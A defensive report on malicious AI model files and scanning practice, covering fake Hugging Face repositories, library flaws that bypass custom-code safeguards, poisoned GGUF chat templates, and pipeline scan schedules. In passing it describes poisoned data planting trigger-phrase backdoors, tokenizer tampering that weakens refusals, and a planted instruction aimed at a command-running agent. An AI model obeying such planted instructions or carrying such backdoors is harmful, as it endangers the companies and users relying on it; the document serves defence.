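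In May 2026, a fake Hugging Face repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model released the month before that finds and removes personal information from text. A team preparing data might use such a model to strip customers' names from support tickets. The attacker copied the model's description into a repository with a similar name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy reached the hub's trending list and had more than 200,000 recorded downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

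The malware came from a Python file called loader.py, which downloaded and ran a program that stole information from Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) also reports that the attacker had copied OpenAI's description word for word. Users had to run the file or an accompanying script themselves, but many model repositories come with instructions to do this. A scan of the weights would not have examined loader.py. A reviewer would have had a good chance of spotting the danger by reading the file, using a tool that flags code which downloads and runs other programs, or checking whether the repository belonged to OpenAI.

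Attackers have used the same disguise to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* on a large number of fake repositories that did this under the name of the Qwen2 model. One of the most popular contained no neural network.

These cases differ in who was behind them and what they stole, but in each the harmful code could sit outside the weights. A company that scanned only large weights files would have missed the JFrog attacker's second repository and the fake Privacy Filter.

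### Flaws in the loading software

Sometimes the vulnerability is in the library that loads a model. Hugging Face's libraries normally refuse to run Python code from a repository unless the user gives permission, and many companies rely on that safeguard. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three vulnerabilities in Diffusers, the company's library for image-generation models, that let a malicious repository bypass the safeguard and run code on any machine that loaded it. A month earlier, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported another Hugging Face flaw that let malicious models run code.

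Scanning model files could not have found these flaws, because they were in separately installed software. A company could scan every artifact it owned, as MDS-02 requires, and still run a vulnerable version of Diffusers. To detect that, it would need a list of its installed libraries and a tool that compares their versions with published vulnerabilities.

A scan of the whole repository could still have reduced the risk by reporting any Python files and any configuration entries that referred to them. That warning would have been useful whether or not the library's safeguard worked. A scanner that ignores bundled code when the user has refused permission to run it would have relied on the user's mistaken assumption that refusing permission keeps the code from running.

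Scanning the weights alone would probably have been falsely reassuring, because an attacker who can run code through the library doesn't need to put anything dangerous in the weights. The remedy is to update the library. Loading unfamiliar models on an isolated machine limits what an attacker can reach if a company hasn't updated yet or the library has a flaw that nobody has published.

A scanner can also correctly report an attack that no longer works. JFrog's *GGUF-SSTI* describes a warning for GGUF templates that try to run Python code on the computer. The only publicly known case in which this succeeds during loading is a llama-cpp-python vulnerability that was fixed in version 0.2.72, so the only machines known to be at risk are those still running a vulnerable version. A company should still reject the file, because the attempt shows that the template's author meant harm.

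### Downloads, infections and unknown attacks

Headlines about these cases tend to use download counts, which are a poor measure of harm. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but as Cornelißen points out, Düzgün acknowledges in the text that downloads are not people. Nobody knows how many computers the five models infected. The Mir2k attack worked only if the user loaded a model and then ran the command it printed. The timdedid attack needed an agent with permission to run commands and a model that followed the false instruction.

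Download counts can also change for reasons unrelated to the attack's success. Downloads of the five models rose from 1,502 on the day of the scan to 2,428 a day later, mostly because of the two Mir2k models, and Faisal cites a later check that found 2,807. Some of the late downloads may have come from researchers examining the files. For the fake Privacy Filter, Claw Times reports that HiddenLayer suspected the attacker of inflating the count, which had reached 244,000. Most of the 667 accounts that "liked" the repository appeared to be automatically generated. A company that treated popularity as a sign of safety could have been misled.

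The download count can also understate the number of affected users, because a company may download a model once, store it in its internal registry and distribute it to many machines. Düzgün argues that the number of affected users can't exceed the number of downloads, which is true if each download goes to one person. The Hugging Face total also excludes the copy on Ollama, whose page showed 173 downloads on 29 November.

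The share of models that are malicious is just as hard to establish. Three scans give very different rates:

| Scan | What the researchers examined | Malicious models confirmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | More than 705,000 models | 91 | About 1 in 7,700 |
| Ali and Case, 2026 | 10,000 models from public hubs | 8 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Düzgün, 2026 | 226,310 repositories with GGUF files | 5 | About 1 in 45,000 |

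These figures don't show whether attacks rose or fell, because the researchers looked for different things in different formats and chose their models differently. Düzgün also left out research samples, which another researcher might have counted as malicious.

All three rates are minimums. Ali and Case checked by hand only the models that a scanner had flagged, so their count excludes any attack that every scanner missed. Individual attacks become public only when someone notices them, and careless attackers are easier to notice. The AI agent that JFrog caught, for example, had published its own passwords. A competent attacker who targeted a single company with a private file would probably never appear in a scan of a public hub.

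Most of the people who found these attacks also have a scanner to promote. JFrog, HiddenLayer and ReversingLabs sell security products, and Düzgün's report recommends gguf-radar, a free tool by the same researcher. This gives them a reason to emphasise large numbers and the failures of other tools, as the word "victims" suggests. There is less reason to doubt that the attacks happened, because Hugging Face disabled the repositories and Düzgün published file hashes that others can check. Claims about how well their own tools work need separate evidence. Cornelißen had not tested gguf-radar, whose public code was two days old at the time, and advised readers to read the code before using it and to run it in isolation.

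## Which files to scan at each stage

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), auditors should check that a company that modifies a model scans its artifacts during data preparation, fine-tuning and integration. The guidelines do not list the files involved. The customer-service assistant project is a useful example because it goes through all three stages.

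Suppose the company chooses an open model with eight billion parameters. The data team cleans several years of support tickets and adds a public dataset of customer questions. The training team trains an adapter on the result and merges it into the base model. The platform team converts the merged model to GGUF, packs it into a container (a bundle of a program and the software it needs) and deploys it. The project then has eight hand-over points:

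| Hand-over point | Files | Usual formats | Checks | Owner | What blocks progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub to intake machine | Base weights, tokenizer, configuration, chat template, bundled code | Safetensors or pickle, JSON, text, Python | Scan of the whole folder, code review, hash comparison with the developer's copy | Security team | Unreviewed code, or a pickle when a safetensors version exists |
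| Outside sources to data team | Helper models, datasets, loading scripts, saved arrays, preprocessing objects | Pickle, joblib, NumPy, Python, CSV | Scan, code review, first use on an isolated machine | Data team | An unread script, or an array that needs pickle |
| Data team to training team | Prepared tickets, preprocessing objects | CSV or Parquet, joblib | Check for unexpected formats, scan of any objects | Training team | A file that can run code and has no recorded purpose |
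| Checkpoint storage to resumed training | Partly trained adapter, optimizer state, training settings | Safetensors, pickle | Hash comparison, scan, restricted loader | Training team | A changed hash, or a refusal by the restricted loader |
| Training to merging | Final adapter and its configuration | Safetensors, JSON | Scan, check of the base model's hash, behavioural tests | Training team | A pickle, or an unknown base model |
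| Merging to conversion | Merged weights, tokenizer, configuration, chat template | Safetensors, JSON, text | Scan, comparison of the smaller files with approved copies | Platform team | An unexplained new or changed file |
| Conversion to registry | Converted model | GGUF | Structure check, template comparison, behavioural tests | Platform team | Unexplained data, or an unapproved template |
| Registry to production | Registry copy, container, serving configuration | GGUF, container image, text | Hash comparison, container scan, configuration review | Platform team | A different hash, or a serious flaw in the serving software |

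An unresolved finding or an incomplete scan blocks progress at every point, so the last column lists only additional reasons to stop. The owner is usually the team whose machines will open the files next, since it has the most to lose, but the security team owns the first check on everyone's behalf.

A small company may divide these jobs between two people, but it should still name an owner for each row. The Cloud Security Alliance's documents don't settle who is responsible for securing the training pipeline. Its implementation guidelines mark this work as not applicable to application providers, while its auditing guidelines give an application provider that fine-tunes a model "direct responsibility" for it.

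### Data preparation

The company should scan its own downloaded copy of the base model before any program loads it. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Scanning Models*, the vendor's commercial scanner fetches the latest version of a Hugging Face repository unless the user specifies another. If the developer updates the repository between the download and the scan, the result applies to files the company doesn't have. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) notes that Hugging Face recommends fixing the version of any model that requires custom code, which also protects users from later changes to the repository.

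File filters can also cause a scan to miss files. Palo Alto Networks' example command scans only .bin and .json files. It is there to illustrate the filter option, but a company that copied it would skip safetensors weights, bundled Python files and any tokenizer vocabulary in a text file.

Tokenizer files seldom contain code, so scanning them for dangerous instructions is unlikely to find much, but they can still cause harm. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split up, which might stop a model from recognising a request it had learned to refuse. The most practical check is to compare the tokenizer's hash with that of the developer's original.

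A public dataset may include a Python script that downloads and arranges the data. Someone should read the script before anyone runs it, since the MalHug study found nine malicious ones. It is safer still to run the script once on an isolated machine, export the data to a plain format such as CSV or Parquet, and pass only the exported files to the training team.

Saved arrays and preprocessing objects are easy to overlook because few people think of them as models. NumPy stores ordinary arrays of numbers as plain data but uses pickle for arrays of arbitrary Python objects. By default, its loader raises an error on pickled arrays, so the data team should keep that setting and stop if the error appears.

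Preprocessing objects, such as a small classifier that sorts tickets by topic, often come as joblib files. Joblib is a Python library that relies on pickle, so these files need the same scan as pickle files. Promptfoo lists NumPy and joblib among the formats that the ModelAudit scanner supports. Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)* lists both formats for the scanner in Azure Machine Learning, a cloud service for building and storing models.

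### Fine-tuning

Checkpoints usually include an optimizer state, a file of running statistics that the training program uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. PyTorch normally saves this file as a pickle, even if the adapter is in safetensors format. Someone who checks only the weights could therefore wrongly conclude that the folder contains no pickles.

The team needs the optimizer state only to resume an interrupted run. It should scan a checkpoint before resuming from it. Before handing over the adapter, it should remove the optimizer state and `training_args.bin`, the training settings file whose harmless use of `getattr` causes false alarms.

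Checkpoints that the team deletes without reopening don't need a scan. A 48-hour run that saves a checkpoint every four hours produces 12. If the team resumes from one of them and keeps only the final result, it has two files to scan. These scans should run on a separate machine, because an intruder who controls the training machine could alter the scanner or its report.

Adapters need a scan even though they are small. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) recommends practices for each stage of a project. For adapters, it lists source-code analysis and a check of software dependencies, but no model-file scanner. Those practices suit the code that trains an adapter, but an adapter saved as a pickle is as dangerous to load as any other pickle.

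A clean scan doesn't show how the adapter affects the model, so the team also needs behavioural tests. Those tests are valid only if the adapter is paired with the right base model. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), an adapter loaded onto a different version of its base produces undefined behaviour. An adapter's configuration usually identifies the base by name, which can refer to several versions, so the team should record the base model's hash beside the adapter's.

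### Integration

Merging adds the adapter's changes to the base weights and writes a complete new set of weights. The merged model's folder also needs a tokenizer, a configuration and a chat template, which the merging program may copy from the base model or the adapter's folder. The platform team should compare these files with the approved copies and ask about any difference.

It should also look for configuration entries that name Python files. If the base model needed custom code, the merged model may still include the entry and the code. Programs that run GGUF models don't need these Python files, so the platform team can pass on only the GGUF file.

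The converted file needs the two GGUF checks that would have exposed the November 2026 attacks, one for unexplained data and one for an altered chat template. The hub's scans are a poor substitute for the template check. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several GGUF models with poisoned templates to Hugging Face, and the completed scan they documented showed no warning. The company can check more reliably by comparing the file's template with the one it approved on intake, or with a version it deliberately changed during fine-tuning.

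A container needs its own scan because it includes other software. Microsoft offers a command-line tool that checks container images for known vulnerabilities. Such a scan could find an outdated library for running GGUF models, but it is not evidence that the GGUF file inside the container is safe. The simplest approach is to scan the model before packing it, then confirm that the copy in the container has the same hash.

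The last check is to compare the registry copy's hash with that of the approved file. The Alliance also asks for another scan at this point.

### Why every new file needs its own result

A scan result applies only to the bytes that the scanner read. Merging, conversion and repackaging produce different bytes, and a compromised program or machine could add malicious content at any of these steps even if every input was clean. Changing the format also changes what the scanner must look for. A scan of the merged safetensors files cannot reveal a program that someone later attached to the GGUF file.

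Repackaged files need another check. If a team puts an approved file in a ZIP archive, the file itself is unchanged, but the archive may also contain other files. The recipient can either scan the whole archive, or unpack it, compare every file with the approved list and reject any that aren't on it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* ask companies to log the scan's configuration, time, lifecycle stage and results, along with a model identifier. The log also needs a hash to link the result to one exact file, because someone could replace the file and keep a name such as "support-assistant-v3". Tan and colleagues propose the same link, and would also record the scanner's version and sign the record so that nobody can transfer the result to another file.

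For the GGUF file, a useful record would contain:

- the file's hash, and the hash of the merged model it came from
- the version of the conversion program
- the scanner's version, settings and result, including any files it skipped
- the time, the stage and the person who approved the file

The company should compute the hash from the same read-only copy that it scans. Otherwise, someone could replace the file between the two steps, and the record would pair a clean scan result with the hash of an unscanned file.

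A model usually consists of several files, so the company also needs a record of the whole set. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a signed manifest, a single list with a hash for each file. It argues that signing the files separately complicates verification and allows them to get out of sync. A manifest also makes an added file easy to notice. The coalition wants every derived model, including fine-tuned and compressed versions, to be newly signed as soon as possible after it is created, because an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication.

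The company can also check merging and conversion by repeating the step on a second machine with the same inputs, settings and software, then comparing the hashes of the two output files. A match is good evidence that neither machine added anything, unless both used the same compromised program. A mismatch may have a harmless cause, such as small differences in how the machines round numbers. Training is much harder to repeat exactly, so this check is less practical for the adapter.

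### What a scan after training can establish

The Cloud Security Alliance's claim that a scan after training makes sure "nothing in the training data or environment introduced attacks" holds only for some attacks. Here are five things that could go wrong while the company fine-tunes its assistant:

| What happened | What changed | Would a scan of the saved files find it? | A better check |
|---|---|---|---|
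| An intruder added a command to the adapter file | Instructions in the file | Yes, if the scanner reads the format and recognises the command | Saving in safetensors, which cannot hold the command |
| An intruder altered the chat template | Text | Only if the scanner examines templates | Comparison with the approved template |
| A dataset script stole passwords | Possibly nothing in the model | No | Code review and restricted network access |
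| Someone planted tickets that taught the model a trigger phrase | Weights | Not reliably | Data review and behavioural tests |
| Ordinary training weakened the model's refusals | Weights | No | The same safety tests on the base and fine-tuned models |

The claim is strongest for the first case, where the saved file contains the evidence. It fails for the poisoned tickets, which change only the weights. The stolen passwords are a different problem, because the damage happens before the scan runs and the model may be entirely clean.

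The last case involves no attacker. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines publicly released fine-tuned models and treats the loss of the base model's safety training as a supply-chain risk. It also notes that the original model usually remains available for comparison. The company can therefore send both models the same harmful requests and check whether its own version answers more of them.

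The Cloud Security Alliance also tells model providers, in the matrix's control on adversarial attacks, to assess their data pipelines for weaknesses to poisoning. But a manager who reads only the sentence about scanning may wrongly accept a clean result as evidence about the training data. The company's records would be more accurate if they listed the result as "no known embedded code found", with the scanner's name and version.

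Product announcements can create the same false impression. In the Microsoft blog post *New innovations in Microsoft Defender*, parulseth (2026) says that the company's model scanning identifies "embedded backdoors". Microsoft's documentation lists malware, unsafe operators and exposed secrets, but not backdoors in the weights. The two descriptions may agree, since "backdoor" can also mean hidden program code. A buyer should ask which meaning applies before relying on the feature.

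### Rules for blocking a file

A scan protects the company only if someone, or some program, acts on the result. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that every artifact must pass before it enters a training, fine-tuning or deployment environment. The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records the reason. Theirs is a position paper with a plan for experiments, so it offers a sensible design but no measurements of how well the gate works. Applied to the assistant, the rules could be:

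| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every required check finished, nothing found, hash recorded | Allow |
| Warning about an unfamiliar function or entry | Quarantine until a named reviewer explains it |
| Incomplete scan, or no suitable check for a file | Quarantine |
| Hash differs from the approved record | Block and find out why |
| Malicious code | Block and begin an investigation |

A reviewer who accepts a warning should record the file's hash with the reason, so that the approval lapses when the file changes. Removing unneeded files, such as the saved training settings, avoids reviewing the same harmless warning after every training run.

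Commercial tools can enforce such rules, though not always by default. The command-line scanner from Palo Alto Networks returns an error code when it classifies a model as unsafe, and a build pipeline (the automated steps that assemble and release software) can use that code to stop. A company that calls the scanner from its own Python code must enforce the decision itself. The product also has both blocking rules and non-blocking rules; the non-blocking ones record a problem but let the model pass.

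Microsoft publishes a sample pipeline step that scans container images with the setting "break: false". According to Microsoft's command reference, the corresponding option returns an error code if the scan finds critical issues. A company that copied the sample unchanged could end up with a scan that reports serious problems without stopping the release. The same mistake is possible with any scanner. To check for it, a company can submit a harmless file that the scanner is known to flag and confirm that the pipeline stops.

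According to Microsoft, Azure Machine Learning scans models in its registries and workspaces once a week, and developers can also start a scan while building or releasing a model. The weekly scan alone may come too late for a model that a company registers on Monday and deploys on Tuesday. A build-time scan can check the model before deployment, and parulseth describes pipeline rules that block unscanned models from being deployed.

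The weekly scan covers only models uploaded to the service, so it would miss a helper model that the data team keeps on its own machine. Microsoft also excludes workspaces and registries that use a private link, a connection that keeps traffic off the public internet. A company with confidential support tickets might well use one. These limits apply to a preview version and may change.

Format support can also differ within one product. Microsoft lists GGUF among the formats the service supports, but an unofficial copy of Microsoft's command reference omits GGUF from the list for the build-time command. The copy may be incomplete or out of date, so the company should test the command on a GGUF file before depending on it.

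A company can leave some of the intake work to a model catalogue. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* describes an arrangement between Hugging Face and Microsoft's Azure cloud that restricts custom code, requires safetensors and scans each model before import. This reduces the risk from the base model but cannot cover the adapter, merged weights or GGUF file, which are created later.

### What to do with an incomplete scan

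If a scan is incomplete, the file should stay in quarantine until someone knows why the scanner stopped. File size is one common reason. At two bytes per parameter, the company's eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, so as a single GGUF file it would exceed Microsoft's limit of 10 GB per file. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 4 GB and fit within the limit. The company could scan the larger version with a different tool, but it could not rely on a clean scan of the smaller version instead.

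If the scanner ran out of time or memory, the team can raise the limit and rescan the file. If it does not support the format, another scanner may support it. As the eBay benchmark showed, a second scanner may flag harmless files as readily as malicious ones, so its warning is a reason for a person to examine the file.

Damaged files need a stricter rule. Lan and colleagues report that ModelScan did not fully analyze any of the ten families of damaged pickles in the eBay benchmark, while ModelAudit and Fickling finished and reported only problems that the researchers classed as unrelated to security. A pipeline that stopped only for security findings would have let these files through. Since a damaged pickle can run harmful instructions before it fails to load, the company should reject it and obtain a fresh copy.

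The pipeline must also detect failed scans. Palo Alto Networks' command-line tool has an option to return an error code when scanning errors occur. A company should turn it on, because it is separate from the setting that blocks unsafe models.

If no scanner can finish scanning a file, the best solution is to ask the developer for a safetensors version. Otherwise, the company can convert the file on an isolated machine that has no passwords, confidential data or network connection, then scan the output and erase the machine. Conversion requires opening the suspicious file, so it should never happen on the training machine. If neither option is practical, the company should choose another model.

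Some files, such as plain-text word lists, have no suitable scanner because they contain nothing for one to examine. To let these files leave quarantine, the company can specify another check for each type, such as a hash comparison for vocabulary files and a review for Python code.

### Responding to a finding

For a critical finding, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends quarantining the model immediately, by stopping its development or removing it from production, and then investigating. The company should keep a protected copy of the file as evidence, because deleting it would make it harder to find out what the code did and where it came from.

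The investigation should first establish whether anyone has loaded the file. The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines recommend logging every time a program loads a model, and the company can check these logs. If nobody loaded the file, the company may only need to reject it and warn the source. If a training machine loaded it, the company should assume the code ran. It should disconnect the machine, replace any passwords and keys the machine could reach, and look for signs of stolen data.

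The next task is to trace what came from the file. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* warns that withdrawing a model can be difficult once people have cached, deployed or fine-tuned it. If the scanner finds malicious code in the base model after the company has deployed the assistant, the adapter, merged weights and GGUF file all need investigation, even if none of them contains the original code, because they came from a machine that an attacker may have controlled. The company can find them quickly using the source hash in each file's record.

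For less serious findings, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests limiting the model's deployment until someone has investigated. After a warning about unusual weights, for example, the company might let a few employees test the assistant without access to customer records or other software. Limited deployment is the wrong response to code that may run when the file loads, because an attacker needs only one machine to steal a password. If the file contains an exposed password, the company should replace the password at once and then produce a file without it.

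Findings also have to reach the right people. parulseth explains that Microsoft's service sends high-confidence malware detections to the security operations team as alerts and shows other results as recommendations attached to the model. A company that uses a simpler scanner can do the same by deciding in advance which results go to its security team and which go to the file's owner.

To keep the assistant available, the company may want to return to an earlier version. The Cloud Security Alliance allows this if the earlier version had a clean scan. A clean scan is necessary but not enough, since an older scanner may have missed the same problem. Before restoring the earlier version, the company should compare its hash with the recorded one, scan it again with current rules and confirm that it doesn't come from the same compromised base model or machine. If the finding concerns the model's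 behaviour, a clean file scan is no reason to trust the earlier version, so the company should repeat on it the behavioural test that exposed the problem.

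## How often to scan

A clean scan result goes out of date when the file changes, or when the scanner's rules improve and could detect something they missed before. Otherwise, another scan adds no information, because most scanners are deterministic, meaning that the same bytes, rules and settings always produce the same result.

There are a few exceptions. A scan that timed out may finish on a less busy machine. A scanner that relies on a language model, such as DITTO, may give different results for the same file, but it makes more sense to repeat that scan several times on the day the file arrives than to spread the repeats over months.

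### What should trigger a scan

A fixed schedule is the least informative of six possible triggers for a scan, because the date alone gives no reason to think anything has changed.

| Trigger | What may have changed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A file arrives | Everything, as the company has no record of it | Full scan |
| Someone changes a file | The bytes | Full scan of the new file |
| A file passes between teams or systems | The bytes, or the rules since the last scan | Hash comparison, then a scan if either has changed |
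| The scanner or its rules are new | The rules | Rescan of every file the new rules could affect |
| A new threat report appears | Public knowledge of an attack | Search of the company's records, then a rescan once the scanner covers the attack |
| A set period has passed | Possibly something the company failed to notice | Scanner update, hash comparison and scan |

Changes to models are common on public hubs. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories by April 2025, or about three versions per repository. A team that always downloads the latest version will keep receiving files it has never scanned. A new version can also add harmful content, like the altered templates in two of the GGUF models that Düzgün found.

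For files in a company's own store, comparing hashes takes less effort than scanning and detects changes more reliably. It works for every format, and nobody has to interpret a warning about an unfamiliar function. If someone replaced the approved customer-service model with a different model that contained no dangerous code, a scanner would pass both files, but their hashes would differ. The company should store the approved hashes on a separate system, so that an intruder who can replace a model cannot also replace its hash.

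The Cloud Security Alliance sets a minimum of comparing hashes once a year, which could leave a tampered model in use for a long time. Software can instead compare hashes each time it loads the file.

Within one company, a hand-over often changes neither the file nor the rules. A matching hash and a recent scan record then give the receiving team the same information as a new scan. MDS-02 still calls for scanning at each hand-over point, so a team relying on the earlier result should write down why, or run the scan again. A file from another organisation needs a new scan because the recipient doesn't know how well the sender's scanner works or how the sender set it up.

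### Updates to scanners and new threat reports

The antivirus program ClamAV shows how much a scanner update can matter. Hugging Face used to warn in its documentation that ClamAV did not cover pickle exploits. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, later announced that it could detect deserialization risks in common model formats such as .pt and .pkl. A clean ClamAV result from before that change is almost no evidence that a pickle is safe, even if the file has not changed since.

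Updates can also fix flaws in a scanner. According to JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), PickleScan's developers fixed three critical flaws on 2 September 2025, about nine weeks after learning of them. Any file cleared only by an earlier version therefore needs a new scan.

Two versions of PickleScan gave similar results, which suggests that many scanner updates will change few verdicts or none. But a company can't know whether an update changes any verdicts until it runs the new version, and the few files whose verdicts change are the ones that matter.

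A company can avoid some rescanning by reading the scanner's release notes. If an update only adds rules for pickles, the company needs to rescan its pickles and any archives that might contain them, but not its safetensors weights. If the notes are vague, rescanning everything is safer.

Some products already respond differently to changed files and changed rules. Code Insight, a software code scanner, runs an incremental rescan when a file's hash has changed and a full rescan when it receives a new set of automated rules, according to Revenera's *Events Resulting in Full or Incremental Rescans*. This is a sensible design for model files too, but the settings can undermine it. Revenera's *Default Rescan Behavior* describes an option to skip unchanged files, which also prevents new rules from being applied to them. Customer-written rules apply only in the first scan and in full rescans that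 someone deliberately starts. A security team could therefore write a rule for a new attack, run an ordinary rescan, and wrongly conclude that none of its older files matched.

Palo Alto Networks describes a way to recheck container images without opening them again. Its product keeps a list of the software in each image and compares the list with new vulnerability data. A company could do something similar with pickles by storing the names of the functions that each file imports. When a scanner's denylist grows, a program could search the stored names in seconds. An update that corrects how the scanner opens or reads files would still require a full rescan, because the old scanner's errors might have left the stored list incomplete.

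A threat report can be useful even before scanners are updated to detect the files it describes. Düzgün's report on the November 2026 attacks included file hashes and YARA rules, which are search patterns that many security tools can read. A company that keeps a hash of every model can check its whole collection against the hashes in a new report on the day it appears. A match is strong evidence that the company has the malicious file, but the lack of a match is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because an attacker can change a file's hash by changing a single byte.

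### Turning risk appetite into an interval

An organisation's risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk it has decided to accept. To turn this into a scanning interval, the organisation can ask how long it would tolerate having a malicious file that an updated scanner could detect.

The following model is an illustration, not a finding from research. Suppose a new detection becomes available at a random moment, and the company updates its scanner and rescans its files every *T* days. The detection might arrive just before a scan, in which case the delay is close to zero, or just after one, in which case the delay is almost *T*. Every delay in between is equally likely, so:

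*average delay = T ÷ 2*

*longest delay = T*

For example, an internal tool that suggests titles for meeting notes might have no access to confidential data and run on an isolated machine. If its owner accepts an average delay of 15 days, *T* is 30 days.

The customer-service assistant needs a shorter interval because it reads customer records. Suppose the company wants to decide what to do about a malicious file within two days of a detection becoming available, and that scanning the files and reviewing a warning can take a day. The review time has to come out of the two days:

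*T = longest tolerated time − time to scan and review = 2 − 1 = 1 day*

If the review took two days, no interval would be short enough, and the company would have to speed up its reviews instead.

The model assumes that the company installs new rules before each scan. A company that scans weekly but updates its scanner once a quarter runs 13 scans per quarter, and 12 of them repeat the previous result. Its longest delay is about three months rather than a week.

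The model also leaves out the time before anyone has written a rule for the attack. If that takes 60 days, weekly scans would detect the file after 63.5 days on average and daily scans after 60.5 days, so switching from weekly to daily would reduce total exposure by only about 5%. For attacks that scanners are slow to recognise, a safer file format or a restricted loader is likely to help more than scanning more often.

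A rescan can't undo code that has already run. If a malicious pickle ran when the company loaded it in March, detecting it in April reveals the intrusion and prevents further loading, but the attacker may have had the company's passwords for a month. If nobody has loaded a stored model, the company can wait until someone wants to use it and then scan it with current rules, which gives better protection than a scheduled scan from three weeks earlier.

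### The cost of rescanning

The eBay benchmark gives a rough idea of how much computer time scanning takes. Lan and colleagues ran each scanner 170 times and reported the median time and the time within which 95% of the runs finished. The last two columns show these times multiplied by 2,000, for a single worker (one copy of the scanner) scanning 2,000 files one after another.

| Scanner | Median time per file | 95% of runs finished within | 2,000 files at the median | 2,000 files at the slower time |
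|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 14.3 seconds | 16.3 seconds | 7.9 hours | 9.0 hours |
| ModelAudit | 0.96 seconds | 2.08 seconds | 32 minutes | 69 minutes |
| Fickling | 0.065 seconds | 0.081 seconds | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |

These figures are only useful for rough planning. The test files were synthetic, and a real checkpoint of many gigabytes could take far longer to read. Lan and colleagues did not record the processor, memory or storage, and they warn against using the times to compare performance across systems. The times also include restarting the scanner for every file, so a tool that scans a whole folder in one run may be faster. A company should time its scanner on 20 or 30 of its own models before setting a schedule.

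The table still shows which intervals are feasible. ModelScan could get through 2,000 files overnight on one worker but could not scan them every hour. The yearly totals, again using the median times, show what a shorter interval costs:

| Interval | Average delay | Scans a year | ModelScan | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 12 | 95 hours | 6 hours |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 52 | 413 hours | 28 hours |
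| 1 day | 0.5 days | 365 | 2,900 hours | 195 hours |

Moving from monthly to weekly scans cuts the average delay by 11.5 days and adds 40 scans a year. Moving from weekly to daily cuts it by only three more days and adds 313 scans, most of which are unnecessary. If a scanner receives new rules twice a month, a company can check for an update every day and rescan only when there is one. It would run about 24 scans a year with the same delay as daily scanning.

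Staff time is likely to cost more than computer time. In Ali and Case's test, ModelAudit flagged 36% of the benign models. At that rate, the first scan of 2,000 harmless files would produce 720 warnings. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 120 hours, compared with about half an hour for the scan.

Later scans should need much less work, because software can match old warnings to the approvals recorded with the file's hash and show the reviewer only the new ones. Each approval should cover a specific warning, not the whole file. Otherwise, an improved rule could find real malware in an approved file and nobody would see the warning.

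### A sample schedule

The schedule below applies these ideas to four groups of models. The intervals are examples, and a company should adjust them to the delays it can tolerate.

| Risk tier | Example | Check for new rules, and rescan if there are any | Rescan regardless | Compare hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | The customer-service assistant, or an agent that can run commands | Daily | Every 30 days | On every loading, and daily |
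| Medium | An internal tool that reads confidential documents | Weekly | Every 90 days | On every loading, and weekly |
| Low | The meeting-title tool | Every 30 days | Yearly | On every loading, and every 90 days |
| Not in use | An old model in the registry | Before the next use | Before the next use | Before the next use, and yearly |

In every tier, a new or changed file needs a scan before anyone loads it. When a relevant threat report comes out, the company should check its stored hashes against it the same day.

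The third column sets the delay in the model above. The scans in the fourth column should find nothing if the company's records are right, but they can expose a failed update, a missing log entry or a setting that someone changed. Some commercial services change their rules without telling customers, so a company that uses one can't tell when a rescan would be worthwhile. It should always scan at the interval in the third column.

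The tier should depend on what an attacker could reach through the file, not on whether the model is part of a product. For example, the helper model that removes names from support tickets never reaches customers, but it processes tickets that still contain those names, so it belongs in the high tier for as long as the data team uses it.

File format also affects how often to scan. An internal tool that can only load its model from an old pickle file might move up a tier, because an undetected attack could run code on the machine.

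### Intervals in standards and products

General security standards leave the interval to each organisation, as MDS-02 does. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, reproduces a US government control on malicious code in *System and Information Integrity (SI)*. The control requires scans of outside files as users download, open or run them, and periodic scans of the whole system at a frequency the organisation chooses. The FedRAMP page sets no frequency, but myctrl.tools lists a FedRAMP value of "at least weekly". A company that works with federal agencies should check which version applies to it.

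Organisations applying the same control set very different scan frequencies. At two Texas universities, TAMU-CC's *SI-3 Malicious Code Protection* specifies monthly scans, while Tarleton's *SI-3* specifies continuous ones.

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires organisations that rely on periodic malware scans to set the scan frequency through a targeted risk analysis, a written assessment of one particular requirement. This became mandatory on 31 March 2025, according to BDO's *PCI DSS V4.0 Targeted Risk Analysis*. WithPCI quotes the objective as a frequency that "addresses the entity's risk". A company could do the same for model files by recording the tolerated delay for each tier, who approved it and why.

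Products have more specific scan intervals. Those below come from Microsoft's *AI model security*, JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, ReversingLabs' *Analysis Rescans* and Cisco's *Periodic rescan*.

| Product or service | What it scans | Documented interval or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco DefenseClaw | Skills, plugins and tool connections of AI agents | Every 60 minutes by default |
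| JFrog Xray | Public models on Hugging Face | Every few hours |
| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | Models in Azure Machine Learning | Weekly, or when a developer starts a scan |
| Hugging Face | Every file in a repository | At each commit (each saved change) |
| ReversingLabs, static analysis | Files that customers submit | Only when someone submits the file again |

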